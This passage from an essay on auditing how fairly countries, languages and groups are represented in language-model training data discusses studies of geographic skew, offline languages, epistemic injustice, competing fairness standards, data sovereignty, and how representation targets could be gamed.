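The two model families had different training data but showed much the same pattern. Population, income per person and the amount of international air travel from each place had no clear relationship with the scores. Colonial history explained part of the pattern. Models did best on countries where English-speaking settlers had become the majority, and worse on other former colonies such as India and Kenya. But both models did better on China, where English is a foreign language, than on Kenya. Dunn and colleagues say they don't know why the skew arises.

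The team also had no record of where the training text came from, so a good source audit might have explained much of the study's results. The study shows only that population and wealth are poor substitutes for such an audit. Language mixing may also have contributed. People in India, Malaysia and the Philippines often combine English with other languages in one message, and some of these tweets could have passed the team's English filters.

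### Knowledge that never became text

A source audit can't detect knowledge that nobody has written down or put online. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li compared the online presence of 7,613 languages with their offline strength, which they based on numbers of speakers and whether children still learn the language. They found that 27% were above the median offline but below it online. They describe these roughly 2,000 languages as having millions of speakers, which can't be true of each one, because only several hundred languages have at least a million. The contrast between individual languages is more convincing. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that supply training text, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large presence there.

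Khanna and Li also warn that a language's large online presence may come from clergy, scholars, learners or the bulk scanning of old books. The Latin in Common Corpus is an extreme case. For a language that people still speak, a large amount of text from such sources could hide how little the community writes online.

Some knowledge enters scholarship only after someone other than the people who first had it confirms it. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes how residents of Flint, Michigan, complained of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water after the city changed its supply. Officials dismissed them until academic researchers found high levels of lead. Before those researchers published, an audit of scholarship on Flint's water would not have detected that residents' knowledge was missing, because it was absent from both the corpus and the baseline,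 leaving the representation ratio undefined (0/0).

Ruiter recommends searching policy documents, songs and other material outside academic publishing, and treating an empty result as a possible sign of silenced knowledge. The next step is to ask members of the group concerned, who may know of recordings, unpublished reports or people to interview that an auditor could not find with better search terms.

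### Four ideas of fair representation

An auditor can't determine from even a complete count what share of the corpus each group's scholarship should have. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, show that "representative" has had several meanings, including a miniature of the whole, a typical example, and a sample that supports accurate conclusions. People who agree that a corpus should be representative may therefore want quite different corpora.

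Scholarship on the Bengal famine of 1943 shows how much the main standards can differ. The shares of published work below are invented, and the third row is a rough estimate based on where people in the province lived.

| Shares in proportion to | India | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 18% | 2% |
| Published work on the famine | 40% | 8% |
| People who lived in Bengal at the time | About one-third | About two-thirds |
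| Strength of evidence | No fixed share | No fixed share |

Representing countries in proportion to their population gives each person equal weight, which suits an opinion survey. For scholarship, it would oddly give China about a sixth of the writing on a famine in Bengal. Representing countries in proportion to their published work avoids this and is the easiest standard to apply. But it reproduces inequalities in research funding and publishing, so a corpus could meet it exactly while containing almost nothing from Bangladesh.

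One argument for representing those affected by an event is that people who lived through it, or whose families did, may know things that appear in no official record. Chasalow and Levy also mention the political argument that people who share an experience are better advocates for others who have had it.

It is difficult to decide who belongs to the group and who can speak for it. In 1929 the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana. Many readers took it as a portrait of America, but the Lynds had left the town's Black residents out of their results. Kay and colleagues recall a related argument by the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak, that elites presume to speak for the people they have disenfranchised. A professor in Dhaka today may have no closer connection to the landless labourers who starved in the Bengal famine of 1943 than a professor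 in London does.

### False balance and the weight of evidence

The main objection to all three proportional standards is that they can create a false balance between well-supported and poorly supported views. The Turkish government denies that the Ottoman Empire committed genocide against the Armenians, and many historians in Turkey have defended its position, but most genocide scholars reject it. Adding work from Turkey until it reached a set share could make the denial look better supported than it is. It could also do the opposite if the developer added work by Taner Akçam, a Turkish historian who is one of the leading scholars documenting the genocide.

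Wikipedia's editors face the same choice between positions. Co-founder Larry Sanger quotes his policy draft of January 2002, under which an article should represent all sides fairly without implying that any is correct. The current policy is to cover significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. This is safer where the evidence is lopsided, but it depends on judging which sources are reliable, and an editor who doesn't know a country's journals may wrongly exclude them.

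Relying on experts to weigh the evidence has a similar weakness. Chasalow and Levy describe how the US Department of Agriculture once estimated harvests by asking volunteers, chosen for their good judgement, about crops in their area. The estimates were inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled the volunteers. The department later asked farmers only about their own farms and eventually switched to random sampling. This solved one problem but ended the department's long relationship with its volunteers, and it gave the sampled farmers no say in how the government used their answers.

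### What epistemic injustice adds

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging someone as a knower. Her summary of the theory, *Forum on Miranda Fricker's Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2008), distinguishes two forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility, as when a jury disbelieves a witness because of skin colour. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to make sense of their own experience because their group has had too little power to shape society's shared concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of women with postpartum depression before doctors recognised it as an illness.

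Kay and colleagues apply the theory to generative AI. They argue that models reproduce the voices that dominate online and that users then give the output more credibility than it deserves. *Equity Bias* (2026) makes a similar argument about models trained on data from dominant groups. Fricker herself has been criticized for not fully acknowledging the Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas before her, and Kay and colleagues accept this as a limitation.

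Under Fricker's definitions, a low count is not always an injustice. Testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and a paywall or a limit on file size can remove an article without anyone doubting its author. If a journal's reviewers reject good Brazilian work because of where it comes from, that is testimonial injustice, but the count would be the same in both cases. Fricker's remedy is to raise credibility to what it would have been without prejudice, which supports judging work on its evidence more than it supports a quota.

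Hermeneutical injustice is a better reason to go beyond the published shares. If a group has had little opportunity to develop and publish its own concepts, weighing the existing texts fairly won't supply them, but new research, interviews or translations might. A developer's choice of training mixture can't replace that work, though it can determine whether the results reach the model.

### When a community refuses

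All four standards assume that inclusion is desirable. Supporters of data sovereignty argue that a community should control how others collect and use its data, which includes the right to refuse. Khanna and Li propose data trusts through which speakers of a language would set the terms of use and share in any income. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has declined to hand its archive of recorded speech to large technology companies because it wants Māori to benefit from what others build with the recordings.

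Deas and colleagues also warn that collecting more African American Language without the speakers' consent could threaten their privacy or spread further caricatures. They cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so people may want a model to understand them without imitating them.

When people refuse to have their work included in a corpus, an ordinary audit would record its absence as underrepresentation and might encourage developers to override the refusal. Auditors should therefore list known refusals separately. It's less clear who has the right to refuse. The argument for that right is strong for ceremonies or family recordings that a community has never made public, and much weaker for a journal article whose author wants as many readers as possible. A government could also invoke sovereignty to keep its critics' work out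 of a corpus.

### How a target could be gamed

If developers or regulators adopted a target for each country's share, governments and companies would have a reason to raise the count by the cheapest means. Suppose a topic slice has 2,000 documents, 100 of them from one country, and the target is 10%. The number of new documents the country needs, x, comes from

(100 + x) / (2,000 + x) = 0.10

so 112 would be enough. A language model could write them in an hour. The Pravda network published millions of articles without any such target, so producing 112 would be no obstacle to a determined government.

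A developer could reach the target without adding any text. If all the documents are the same length, training on the country's 100 documents 2.1 times instead of once raises its share of the training tokens to about 10%. This repeats the same authors' work and adds no new authors. Institutions could also change the labels. Some Saudi universities have paid highly cited researchers based elsewhere to list the university as an affiliation, which raises its publication count even though most of the research happens abroad.

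An auditor could reduce flooding by choosing the topics after training has finished, counting distinct authors and works as well as tokens, and checking a random sample of the authors against university records. Counting only articles in established journals would stop most of the flooding, but it would also exclude the small journals and unpublished work that a target might be meant to help. Having a specialist read some of the documents is slower but avoids that trade-off, because the specialist can accept a good unpublished thesis and reject a fabricated article.

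### Close reading by specialists

In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) apply close reading to models' answers. The two South African scholars gave 28 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot and analysed what the 112 responses left out as well as what they included. In one set of prompts, they asked for stories about people whose names suggest different ethnic groups. Schalk, who has an Afrikaner name, got a detailed plan for an engineering degree, while Mthokozisi, who has a Zulu name, got private hopes and hardships to overcome. Both characters are sympathetic, so a count of insults or negative words could easily miss the difference.

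Sixteen responses were about development, including how African countries can achieve it. None mentioned the historian Walter Rodney's theory that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment, and none named Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon or Achille Mbembe. McKenna and Tshuma recognised these writers as part of one tradition. Labelling writers by origin would have put them in separate groups, since Rodney came from Guyana and Fanon from Martinique.

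The study is small, and the prompts didn't ask for theories or authors. McKenna and Tshuma suggest that the tradition is too rare in the training data to appear in the models' answers, but they didn't examine the training data. They also note that models can write about African thinkers when asked, which suggests that the models learned something about these writers but didn't include it. Asking each model directly what Rodney argued would help separate the two explanations.

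An auditor could use the same approach on a corpus. For the Bengal famine, two historians who disagree about its causes could each read the same 150 documents, drawn at random from the slice, with authors' names and affiliations hidden. For each document, they would record what it argues, whose evidence it uses, and whether it treats people in Bengal as sources of ideas or only as victims. The auditor would then restore the names and affiliations to see whether these features vary with origin. The historians could also list arguments they expected but didn't find, and the auditor could search the whole corpus for them, because a random sample of 150 has about a 5% chance of missing a view that appears in 2% of documents (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the historians disagree about a document, the auditor should publish both readings, since their disagreement may be part of the dispute over the famine.
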